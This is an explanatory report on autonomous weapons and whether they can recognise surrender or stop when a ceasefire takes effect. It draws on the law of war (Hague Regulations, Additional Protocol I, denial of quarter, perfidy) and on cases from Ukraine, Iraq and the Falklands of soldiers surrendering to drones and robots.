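# Can autonomous weapons recognise surrender and stop when a war has ended?

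## Autonomous weapons and the two ways fighting stops

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used mines, a simple kind, for more than a century, and both sides in the war in Ukraine are now testing drones that use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out their own targets. Fighting normally stops in one of two ways, either when a person or unit surrenders or when the warring sides agree to stop and order their forces to do so. Both depend on somebody on the other side noticing and then holding fire, which soldiers sometimes fail to do. If nobody is steering a weapon at the moment it strikes, it is not obvious who or what would notice.

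### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above is close to the one in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a 2025 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC is the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something around it, such as heat, movement, shape, speed, weight or sound, and it strikes when the measurements match a target profile. A target profile is a general pattern, such as the shape, infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The user has therefore chosen a kind of target and usually an area, but not the specific target or the exact time of the strike, and probably will not know either beforehand.

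Governments have nearly agreed on the same test. A group of governmental experts (GGE) has been discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under a United Nations arms convention. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still meet this definition if a person sets the target's parameters in advance. Whether a mine meets it is arguable, because a pressure plate identifies very little, and the draft allows certain types of system to be excluded later. The ICRC, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called the wording workable and urged states not to weaken it. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, but a conference that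 November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

A remotely operated weapon also has no crew on board, but a person decides on its attacks over a communications link. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, describes a squad of five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied some small buildings north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region. Ukrainian operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots, without sending any troops. People did the killing here, although newspapers call such machines killer robots. An operator who is watching the scene can in principle see a man put his hands up, or take a call from headquarters saying that the fighting is over.

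That is possible only while the link works. An enemy can easily jam radio. Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian operators use for ground robots, is harder to block, but Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that it is "not impervious", and Russia is working with China on ways to block it. One way round the problem is to build machines that need no link, so the pressure towards autonomy comes largely from the same jamming that would stop an operator from calling off an attack.

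Some weapons are borderline cases. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced a successful combat trial of an interceptor drone in the Kharkiv region. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), in *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини*, relays his description: an operator picks an incoming Shahed attack drone on a screen and clicks once, the interceptor flies out, and near the end AI recognises the target and steers into it. Fedorov said 95 per cent of the process was automated. The drone still falls outside the definition, because a person picked the target. The ICRC likewise excludes weapons that merely navigate by themselves or lock on to a target somebody has already chosen, as well as software that advises human decision-makers.

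### Autonomy without AI

Autonomous weapons do not require AI, and the ICRC counts several old and fairly crude weapons as autonomous. A mine is the clearest example. Someone lays and arms it, and then the weight of whatever comes along sets it off. The pressure plate is the sensor, and the target profile consists only of a certain weight.

A close-in weapon system is a fast-firing gun, usually on a warship, that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they hit. In its automatic mode, a radar detects an approaching object, a computer checks whether its speed and course fit those of an incoming missile, and the gun fires if they do. Navies had such guns around 1980. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. In many models an operator watches the video and picks the target, so those models are remotely operated. Others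 have a mode in which the munition attacks whatever fits its target profile. That profile can be an enemy radar's signal, which the munition can recognise without machine learning.

A weapon's sophistication matters less for stopping than its exposure time, which is the time between activation and strike. For a ship's gun, this may be minutes or hours, with the crew standing by. A loitering munition flies for as long as its fuel or battery lasts. A mine can remain active for decades, long after the war it was laid for has ended.

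Exposure time also matters legally. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a human can judge whether the attack is lawful. On this view, the commander must consider every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and each strike. Those changes include a soldier surrendering. They may also include a ceasefire, which is much easier to foresee over the next two years than over the next twenty minutes.

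### Present use

Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons in ways that limit these difficulties. According to the ICRC, the usual targets are missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships. Most of the weapons operate only where there are no civilians, or behind barriers that keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can cancel or suspend an attack. Mines are the major exception, because armies have scattered them with far less restraint, and the resulting harm led states to write treaties specifically about them.

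With that kind of supervision, the weapon rarely has to recognise surrender itself. An incoming missile has nobody aboard to surrender. The crew of a warship or radar post might want to surrender, but the supervising operator can notice and intervene. The operator can also switch the gun off when a ceasefire takes effect.

The ICRC sees this practice loosening, and points to AI in targeting, swarms, and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions that can be used against more kinds of target and in more places. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and argues that a ban would work best before anyone develops them. It is concerned for soldiers as well as civilians. In its August 2026 submission, the ICRC said it was hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not put wounded, sick or surrendering combatants at serious risk of unlawful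 attack. If the following account is right, someone had already used such weapons in 2024.

### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that autonomous drones had killed soldiers in eastern Ukraine two years earlier. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the report, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) flew towards the front line near Bakhmut, and that two Russian soldiers died. A later article in the same journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck.

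The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns the company that made the drones. He called the setting "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video to watch, and that "Everything it sees will be killed". According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he told New Scientist that his company had not repeated the trial.

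The claim comes from one man, who makes drones for a living and so has a commercial interest in it. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and has good reason not to, because Ukraine's own rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. But his account is technically plausible, and he was describing his own company's part in something many people would condemn, which is some reason to believe him. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats the deaths as fact and as probably the first of their kind. With only this man's word as evidence, the deaths seem probable rather than established.

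Kokhanovskyy describes a target profile that covered everything the drones found in the area, with no exception for a man who had thrown away his rifle. If the account is true, the drones would have treated a surrendering soldier like any other target. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, so if one of the two soldiers did try to surrender, there is probably no record of it to check.

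### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The second case has better evidence. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes how Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage reconstructed the attack. According to their reconstruction, operators sent the drone to that petrol station, and it was to choose its own target on the last stretch. Its developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there.

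Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, lists the investigators' reasons for concluding that nobody was flying the drone. The cheap Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. Inside, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The module in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code showing which kinds of object it would attack.

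These findings come from Ukraine, which is at war with the country it accuses. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones from the attack, and Nvidia confirmed what the photographs showed, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Still, a missing antenna is hard to explain away, and Ukrainian experts had found similar wreckage before the July attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) cites experts who go a little further and call these the first deaths that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

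Both cases remain unusual. Meduza reports that, until recently, the two armies' only large-scale use of machine vision was to lock onto targets an operator had already chosen. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military officials say people still decide on lethal force, while developers warn that autonomous weapons are getting closer. According to Fedorov, Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-held Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

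### Surrender and the endings of wars

Everyday speech uses "surrender", "ceasefire" and "peace" loosely, and the differences matter here.

Surrender is a clear sign by a person or unit that they will stop fighting and submit to the enemy. If the sign meets the legal test for surrender, the law protects them from attack as hors de combat, French for "out of the fight". A capitulation is an agreement by which a commander or government surrenders its forces. A ceasefire is an agreement or order to stop attacks in a stated area from a stated time, for a limited or open period. An armistice is a formal agreement between the warring sides that suspends or ends military operations. A peace treaty ends the war itself and settles the terms between the states that fought it.

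Fighting can stop because one person surrenders or because the whole war ends. Whether an autonomous weapon can respond depends on whether it can detect that the person has surrendered and whether it can receive a message that the war has ended.

To recognise surrender, a weapon has to perceive it. Any evidence will be in front of its sensors, such as raised hands, a dropped rifle or a man walking slowly towards the other side's trench. The weapon needs no radio link to detect these signs, but it does need sensors good enough to register them and software that can interpret them and withhold the strike. It can fail by attacking someone who has surrendered (a missed surrender) or by sparing someone who is still fighting (a false surrender reading). Reducing one error tends to increase the other.

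Better sensors would not help a weapon recognise that a war has ended. A tank has the same shape, heat and sound after an armistice as it had the day before, and its crew may have no intention of surrendering. The weapon therefore needs to receive a stop order, which is a message from a recognised authority telling forces or weapons to cease attacks. It also needs a way to confirm that the order came from that authority, because an enemy would gain a great deal by sending a false one in the middle of a battle. If Moscow and Kyiv had signed a ceasefire while the Zaporizhzhia drones were in the air, the drones could not have received a stop order because they had no antenna to pick it up.

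A weapon could pass either test and fail the other. One that recognises surrender well but has no receiver would spare a man with his hands up, yet keep destroying tanks after an armistice until it stopped working. A weapon with a perfect communications link and a crude target profile would stop as soon as the armistice began, but would already have killed people who tried to surrender an hour earlier. Capitulation involves both surrender and the need to receive a message. When a general surrenders an army, the agreement covers thousands of soldiers at once, many of whom will be asleep, driving, or still carrying their rifles to the place where they are to hand them in. Nothing in their behaviour would show a sensor that they had surrendered, so their safety depends on the message getting through.

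## What counts as surrender in law

The law forbids killing a soldier who has surrendered, but no treaty describes what he must do to surrender. States wrote down the prohibition more than a century ago and left the definition of surrender to military manuals and custom. An autonomous weapon would have to detect surrender under definitions that differ from one another.

### The treaty rules

The Hague Regulations on land warfare, which states adopted in 1899 and revised in 1907, are the oldest of the treaties still in force. Article 23(c) forbids killing or wounding a soldier who has put down his weapons, or can no longer defend himself, and has surrendered "at discretion", which means without conditions. Article 23(d) forbids declaring that no quarter will be given, which means that beaten enemies will not be spared. Lawyers call this refusal "denial of quarter".

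Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states, has four relevant articles. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, and gives feigned surrender as an example. Article 40 forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or conducting hostilities on that basis. Article 41 forbids attacking anyone who is hors de combat. A person is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. He loses that status if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. Article 42 protects people parachuting from an aircraft in distress.

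The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the Hague Regulations and customary law bind it. Customary law includes the duty not to attack people who have surrendered, according to *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018). For civil wars, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Rule of Surrender* (Kryńska, 2019) traces the duty to Additional Protocol II, which requires humane treatment of people who have stopped taking part in the fighting and repeats the ban on ordering that there be no survivors.

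Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or "in the circumstances, should" recognise, as hors de combat. An attacker can therefore break the rule without noticing that anybody has surrendered. Umbrello and Wood point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that the attacker commits a war crime under the protocol only if he knew the person was hors de combat. When an autonomous weapon misses a surrender, often nobody will have known of it, though somebody perhaps should have, so the attack may break the rule without being a war crime under the protocol.

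The protection matters most between surrender and capture. A soldier does not become a prisoner of war until he is in the enemy's hands, and Michael Cottier, in a legal commentary that the Case Matrix Network quotes, explains the ban on attacking people hors de combat as a way of protecting him until then. Buchan notes that an attack on a legitimate target nearby may still lawfully kill him, provided that the expected incidental harm is not excessive.

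### A soldier with his hands up

Buchan proposed a three-stage test for surrender on land, drawing on military manuals and a few disputed incidents. The person must perform a positive act that clearly shows they no longer intend to fight. The enemy must reasonably be able to discern it in the circumstances. The person must then submit unconditionally to their captor's authority. This is one scholar's reconstruction from rather limited state practice, but the treaties offer nothing as specific.

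A soldier who leaves his rifle in a trench, climbs out and raises his hands is signalling surrender in the least disputed way, and many states' military manuals accept it. Under the official commentary on Article 41, a soldier surprised by the enemy can even surrender by raising his arms while still carrying a weapon. He must still act, because the burden of making his intention clear is on him.

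Retreat alone does not count as surrender. In 1991 American forces kept attacking Iraqi troops who were retreating near the Kuwaiti border, and critics objected. The US Department of Defense replied that a retreating force remains dangerous. It cited the 1st Marine Division, which defeated two Chinese armies while fighting its way out of the Chosin Reservoir in Korea in 1950. The ICRC also accepts that the law allows attacks on retreating forces.

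Whether an attacker should have seen a soldier's raised hands depends on the light, the distance and the pace of the fighting. Buchan thinks it may be unreasonable to expect an attacker moving fast at night to notice. A commander who has the enemy pinned down has more time, and may have to use binoculars or night-vision goggles if he has them ready and can do so without compromising the operation. In 1991, American tanks with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had sought to surrender. The Department of Defense argued that a soldier who fights to the last possible moment runs the risk that his opponent will not see the surrender, will not understand it, or will be unable to halt the assault in time.

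The soldier must also do as his captors tell him. Buchan interprets state practice to mean that refusing to kneel, stand still or keep quiet is a hostile act, which ends the protection. But the orders must be reasonable. In the Falklands War of 1982, the British army's director of legal services took the view that troops still under fire from other Argentines could stay where they were and order the men who had surrendered to come forward, but could not insist if those men would have to walk into crossfire.

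This test fits autonomous weapons badly because it assumes that somebody is there to look and then give orders. If nobody is watching, a lawyer could argue that the strike was lawful because nobody could reasonably have discerned the surrender, but that would reward an army for not looking. Buchan's binoculars example suggests a better answer, which is that the attacker has to take feasible steps to check. A commander who picks a weapon that cannot check, when he could as easily have used one that can, has arguably failed to take those steps.

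### White flags and other signals

States disagree about whether a white flag means surrender. The military manuals of Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender. The United States, Canada and Côte d'Ivoire do not, and the American view is that it signals only a wish to negotiate. According to the British manual, the flag is legally only a request that the other side receive a communication, but in practice it has come to mean surrender when individual soldiers or small parties show it during a fight. Buchan concludes that the flag by itself is not a legally recognised sign of surrender, and worries that some armies are teaching their soldiers otherwise.

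Confusion about what a white flag means may have led to deaths at Goose Green, in the Falklands. Some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two of his men went forward to accept what they took to be a surrender. Argentine fire killed all three. Apparently one group of Argentines was trying to surrender and another was not. American military lawyers teach the incident as a reason to treat the flag as a request to talk and to expect whoever raises it to come forward.

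The ICRC uses the white flag to illustrate its point that no single, legally agreed method of surrendering exists. The legal disagreement probably matters less in combat than it appears to, because an attacker who sees a white cloth above a trench has a reason to check before firing, whichever manual he trained on. But a programmer writing rules for a weapon would have to decide what the cloth means, and two allied armies might decide differently.

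Vehicle crews have their own conventions for surrendering, and *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) describes several. A tank crew typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and climbs out on top or stands beside the tank. A submarine crew can announce surrender by underwater telephone, or surface, fly a white flag and go on deck or into the boats. Warship crews use flags and lights, and the traditional sign is to lower, or "strike", the ship's own flag. Some of these signals would be easier for a machine to detect than a frightened person's gestures.

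Aircraft crews have almost no recognised way to surrender in flight. The 1987 commentary on the protocol describes waggling the wings while opening the cockpit as a generally accepted signal. Sparrow, writing almost thirty years later, found no widely agreed way for an aircraft to surrender in air-to-air combat. His account seems closer to modern practice, since the crew of a fast jet can hardly open the cockpit in flight. They can bail out, and Article 42 then protects them during the descent.

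### Surrendering to an aircraft

In 2007 the crew of an American Apache attack helicopter in Iraq fired on a truck carrying two insurgents. The men got out, and the crew radioed headquarters that the men wanted to surrender. Headquarters relayed a military lawyer's advice that they could not surrender to aircraft and were still valid targets. The crew opened fire again and eventually killed both. The story became public in October 2010, when WikiLeaks published classified American military logs and the Guardian reported on them.

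Adam Roberts, an Oxford scholar of the laws of war, told the newspaper that the advice was "dogmatic and wrong". He thinks people on the ground can surrender to an aircraft, but must do so clearly and unequivocally. Buchan agrees.

The three-stage test supports them. The crew reported the offer to surrender, so they had clearly discerned it. The lawyer's best argument would have been about submission, since a helicopter crew cannot search or handcuff anyone. But the rule on surrender requires an attacker only to stop attacking, not to take prisoners. If the men had tried to drive away, they would have lost their protection under Article 41, but the lawyer's advice, as the log records it, was a blanket claim about aircraft and did not depend on anything the men did.

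Stephen Coleman, a military ethicist whom Sparrow cites, holds that nobody can surrender unless the other side has a unit able to accept the surrender and take control of them. If he is right, nobody could surrender to most autonomous weapons, so the weapons would not need to recognise the attempt. Sparrow rejects this, and the treaty text supports him. The test in Article 41 is whether the person clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and it doesn't mention whether anyone is able to take him prisoner. In any case, forces in Ukraine have since used drones to take prisoners.

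### Feigned surrender

Perfidy is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by abusing a protection that the law gives. Soldiers commit perfidy if they put up their hands, wait for the enemy to come out of cover and then shoot. This also endangers soldiers on their own side who later try to surrender in earnest, because the enemy no longer believes them. Sparrow regards the practice of surrender as valuable and easily destroyed by such abuse, which gives every side a strong reason to punish those who fake it.

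At Goose Green, whether the killing of three British soldiers was perfidy would depend on who fired. It was arguably treacherous if the men who had raised the flag fired the shots, but not if other Argentines did so without knowing about the flag. Soldiers coming under fire at such a moment cannot tell which has happened.

An attacker may lawfully fire on people who appear to be surrendering if he has good reason to conclude that those particular people are faking. A commander whose troops have been deceived by a false surrender can order them to stay in cover and make the next group strip to the waist and come forward slowly, but he cannot order them to refuse all further surrenders, because that would be an order to give no quarter.

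Faking surrender to an autonomous weapon might be easy. Soldiers could signal surrender whenever one appeared and pick up their rifles when it had gone. Sparrow calls this illegal as well as unethical, and points out that it might go unpunished if the weapon sent back no pictures. It is less clear that it would be perfidy, because Article 37 covers only killing, injuring or capturing an adversary, and a soldier who deceives a drone and later shoots it down has not killed, injured or captured anyone. It is lawful to cease fire when a superior weapon arrives, in the hope that it will pass by. Designing the weapon to reject fake surrenders would also make it more likely to kill people who meant to surrender.

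### The outmatched enemy

An attacker must respect a clear surrender but does not have to invite one. He may open fire without warning, even if the other side is hopelessly outgunned. Buchan derives this from the rule that a person who wants to surrender must act to do so, and remains a target until then.

Article 42 makes an exception for someone who parachutes from an aircraft in distress and lands in enemy territory. The enemy must give him a reasonable opportunity to surrender before attacking, unless he is plainly engaging in a hostile act. Airborne troops do not get this protection because they are arriving to fight. An autonomous weapon programmed to attack people would therefore have to distinguish a shot-down pilot from a paratrooper and give the pilot time to surrender.

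Human rights law may add another exception in civil wars. Some lawyers argue that a state which controls an area well enough to arrest a rebel must try to do so before using force. In 1982, the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that Colombia had violated human rights law when its police killed people without giving them a warning or a chance to surrender. International bodies have not applied this requirement consistently, and Buchan considers the law unsettled.

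Umbrello and Wood would go much further. They start from the clause in Article 41 that protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". They imagine a Coalition tank brigade in the 1991 Gulf War that comes across a platoon of Iraqi infantry in the desert. The Iraqis have no radio, nobody else is near, and their rifles have no effect on the tanks. Umbrello and Wood argue that these men are already out of the fight and that the tank crews may not simply kill them, even though they are healthy and armed and have shown no wish to surrender. If Coalition infantry are walking beside the tanks, the Iraqis are no longer protected in this way, because they could kill some of those soldiers. On their view, the protection depends on the Iraqis being powerless to harm their enemy, which is a narrower condition than being unable to defend themselves.

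By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon must spare more people the less vulnerable it is. On this view, an autonomous Reaper drone on its way to strike an insurgent leader must not attack a company of heavily armed fighters it passes over if they cannot harm it. It may attack the same company if it is escorting Navy SEALs whom the fighters could shoot.

Existing law supports part of this. Buchan accepts that a person can be in the enemy's power without physical capture, if he is so completely at the enemy's mercy that he no longer poses a military threat. But the Iraqi platoon does not seem to meet that standard. Its riflemen cannot hurt the tanks, but they can walk away and shoot at infantry the next day, which is why states insist on the right to attack retreating troops. Umbrello and Wood face the same difficulty with a supply train far behind the front and defenceless against aircraft.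 They concede that attacking it is legal and that they have no direct answer to the objection. They also accept that people can reasonably disagree about the platoon.

This argument is best read as a proposal to extend the law, since armies do not fight this way and military manuals do not require them to. Even if states adopted it, it would do little to protect soldiers from the weapons now in use, because a soldier with a shotgun can shoot down a small quadcopter and so is not powerless against it.

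### Denial of quarter

Article 40 governs how a force fights, and a commander can violate it even if no particular soldier has surrendered. The ICRC glossary entry *quarter denial* defines the practice as refusing to spare anybody's life, even that of people who clearly express their intention to surrender. A weapon that cannot recognise surrender will not spare someone who surrenders, which raises the question of whether a commander who uses one against people is denying quarter.

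The ICRC thinks he may be, depending on the circumstances and manner of use. It is most concerned about weapons used in swarms or otherwise at scale, because the user could then expect many strikes on people who were already hors de combat when the weapons selected them, leaving no survivors.

Sparrow separates weapons by how much happens between release and impact. A heavyweight torpedo may run for up to forty minutes, and the ship it is chasing might surrender in that time. Sinking the ship would then be a tragedy but not a war crime, because the person who fired had a legitimate target in view and no sign that it was about to surrender. Sparrow describes such a weapon as being on a tight leash. A weapon on a long leash roams a wide area for a long time and attacks targets that no human has looked at. Enemies who try to surrender to it may have no chance of succeeding, and whoever released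 it knew that or should have known.

Article 40 arguably forbids an intention, and a commander may sincerely wish that his weapon were better at recognising surrender. Sparrow accepts this, and says that such a commander is guilty only of using a means of warfare that fails to safeguard the opportunity to surrender. Whether the commander breaks the rule depends on whether Article 40 requires him to safeguard that opportunity or only forbids him from denying it deliberately and absolutely.

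The narrower reading has a good deal in its favour. The law does not require attackers to offer a chance to surrender, and it permits anti-tank mines, which cannot recognise a surrender. A 1999 commentary on the statute of the International Criminal Court, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, says that the ban on denying quarter does not outlaw any particular weapon in itself. But it adds that the parties to a conflict forgo using weapons in a way that would amount to refusing quarter, so a commander cannot clear himself just by showing that he never ordered it.

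The reply about intention therefore refutes the claim that every weapon that cannot recognise surrender denies quarter, but not the ICRC's more limited claim. Article 40 bans conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors, as well as ordering or threatening it, so the ban should cover more than orders and threats. Suppose a commander sends a swarm to kill everyone in a trench line, knowing that it will strike the men who come out with their hands up as surely as those who keep shooting. He is conducting hostilities on that basis, whatever he hopes will happen. But if a single munition that circles over a road for twenty minutes looking for vehicles hits a crew who have just surrendered, the better questions are whether the user took feasible precautions and whether he should have foreseen it.

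Between those cases the answer is uncertain, and Sparrow says he is conflicted. He can imagine the risk of striking those who have surrendered being so low that a commander could properly accept responsibility for it. But it still seems wrong to him to launch a weapon that might strike a target months later whether or not the target has surrendered. If the drones' maker described the reported test near Bakhmut accurately, it is closer to the swarm.

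## Surrender to drones and ground robots

Soldiers have been surrendering to uncrewed machines since at least 1991. In every case with a reasonably full account, a person was watching through the machine's camera and could decide to hold fire, so the soldiers were really surrendering to that person. News reports sometimes wrongly suggest that the machines were autonomous. The cases are still useful because they show how much an operator has to do when someone surrenders to a machine, much of it after recognising the surrender.

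### Faylaka Island, 1991

During the Gulf War, American battleships shelled Iraqi positions on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City. To see where the shells were landing, they flew the Pioneer, a reconnaissance drone with a camera and a noisy two-stroke engine. According to the U.S. Navy's *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*, the USS Missouri had already devastated the island's defences when the USS Wisconsin sent its own Pioneer over at low altitude so that the Iraqis would hear it. The Iraqis guessed that more shelling was coming and waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets at the drone. The drone's crew called the ship's commanding officer and asked, "Sir, they want to surrender, what should I do with them?"

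The details are uncertain. A separate U.S. Navy history of the war credits the Missouri's drone, describes hundreds of soldiers with white flags, and places the episode among events after the ceasefire of 28 February. A caption from the picture agency Aflo Images credits the Wisconsin's drone, mentions only "several" soldiers, and adds that American ground forces captured them later. The post *Drone of the Day* says that its writer's sceptical book about military drones, *Unmanned*, completely debunks the story, but the post gives no evidence for this.

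Something like it probably happened. The Navy says that all its Pioneer units at various times saw Iraqis trying to signal to the drone, possibly to surrender. But if the men waved their flags after the ceasefire, the battleships should not have been shelling them anyway, and the surrender saved nobody's life.

### The "I Want to Live" procedure

Ukraine turned surrender to drones into a routine procedure. A video released in November 2022 showed a surrender to a drone in the eastern Donbas region. Nobody had planned it, but its success persuaded the Ukrainian military to expand on the idea, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Deccan Herald. *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones* (Balachuk, 2022) reports that on 13 December the General Staff published a video in Russian with instructions for surrendering to a quadcopter.

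A Russian soldier who wants to surrender first contacts "I Want to Live", a project run by the Ukrainian government body responsible for prisoners of war. The project's *About the project* page directs him to a Telegram chatbot, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also gives a short phone number that works inside Ukraine. The project's coordinators send him instructions and, if he needs them, the coordinates of a meeting point. Meduza (2022) adds that they give him a time window for the drone's arrival. He then has to reach the meeting point on time, which may mean slipping away from his unit.

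When the quadcopter appears, the soldier looks at it and raises his arms. According to a description of the video that Vulners reposted, the drone then moves up and down a few metres and heads at walking pace towards the nearest Ukrainian troops, and the soldier follows. If the battery runs low, the drone returns to base. The soldier must stay where he is until a replacement arrives, then look at it and raise his arms again. At the end of the route, Ukrainian soldiers take him prisoner.

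Most of the difficulty is resolved before the drone takes off, because the operator expects a particular man at a particular place and time. His raised arms only have to confirm what the operator already believes. The drone's bobbing presumably shows the man that somebody has seen him, which he could not know if he were waving a cloth at a passing drone. Ukrainian troops also benefit, because he comes to them and they need not walk forward to collect prisoners, as the British lieutenant did at Goose Green.

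Ukraine said the aim was to make surrender safer. There was some need for that, partly because of Ukrainian conduct. A video had circulated the previous month showing what Meduza describes as Ukrainian troops executing at least ten Russian captives near the village of Makiivka.

The procedure requires a phone, a connection and some time to plan, and a soldier under attack may have none of these. For people who cannot get in touch first, the project's website now advises dropping the weapon, raising both hands, holding a piece of white cloth if possible, shouting that they surrender, and obeying the Ukrainian soldiers. This works only within earshot of a Ukrainian position. Ukrainian forces also drop leaflets, and UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, reports that these increasingly explain how to surrender to a drone. "I Want to Live" says several thousand Russians have surrendered voluntarily,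 but does not say how many followed a drone.

### The dugout in Kharkiv region

On 9 July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that its drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners without any infantry fighting. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* describes the brigade's footage, in which an aerial drone strikes, a ground robot explodes at the entrance to a dugout, and Russian soldiers hold up a handwritten sign saying they want to surrender. A still shows men lying on the ground.

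The rest of the story comes from the operators. They say the robot carried three anti-tank mines, with a little over 20 kilograms of explosive. The blast did not fully destroy the dugout, so they were ordered to hit it again. A second robot was already moving in when two surviving Russians put out their cardboard sign. The Ukrainians flew down a Mavic, a small Chinese quadcopter that both armies use for reconnaissance, and beckoned with it. The two men followed it and lay down where it led them. Ukrainian infantry then moved in.

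Other accounts of this capture differ. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that uncrewed machines alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war, and that the Russians there had surrendered. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* could not determine which operation he meant. It considered a robot assault north of Kharkiv in December 2025, but the Ukrainians who later entered that position reported finding corpses, and there was no report of prisoners. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026) identifies the operation as the one in July 2025, which fits better. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A drone lab on the front lines* describes the July operation as yielding seventeen prisoners and involving a robot that broadcast "Surrender or die". The brigade's own account, with two men and a cardboard sign, is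 more believable because its footage shows the sign and because a unit has little reason to understate its success.

"Without infantry" is also an exaggeration. An assault team was waiting to clear the trees around the dugout, and took them over within fifteen minutes of the surrender. One operator said that nobody had fired a shot, but the attackers had used explosives. The brigade's post referred to the Russians "who survived", so others may have died in the dugout.

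These two men had perhaps seconds to make themselves understood and had not arranged their surrender beforehand. They lived because someone was watching the video, could read Russian, and had the authority to stop the second robot. It is unclear whether software would have understood their cardboard sign.

### The armed robot near Lyman

In late January 2026 a second video spread, this time of a Droid TW-7.62, a robot about the size of a washing machine, armed with a machine gun. In the video, three Russian soldiers come out of a building with their arms raised, and one seems to be covered in blood. A separate drone appears to be watching them, according to *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot* (Tangermann, 2026).

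The robot's manufacturer, the Ukrainian company DevDroid, supplied most of the context. Khomenko (2026), in *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter*, reports the company's statement that the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade was operating the robot near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, and forced the three men to surrender without exposing its own soldiers to direct fire. The footage is consistent with that account but does not show what made the men come out, and DevDroid sells armed robots, so it benefits if people credit the robot.

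Tangermann writes that the robot "uses AI to autonomously identify targets", but identifying a target is different from deciding to fire at it. He uses the phrase "remotely-operated ground robots" at the start of the same article. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the machine remotely piloted and explains that DevDroid's software uses several cameras, including a thermal one, to help operators detect people at longer range. None of these accounts describes the robot firing without an operator.

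Ground robots are in some ways further from autonomy than aerial drones. John Hardie of the Foundation for the Defense of Democracies, an American research group, told reporters in February that ground robots need constant attention because rough ground is so hard to navigate, and that autonomous navigation was not yet reliable. An aerial drone can fly itself between waypoints and reconnect after a short loss of signal. In both the July and January cases, the ground robot's operators also seem to have had an aerial drone overhead, which would put at least two cameras on the surrendering men.

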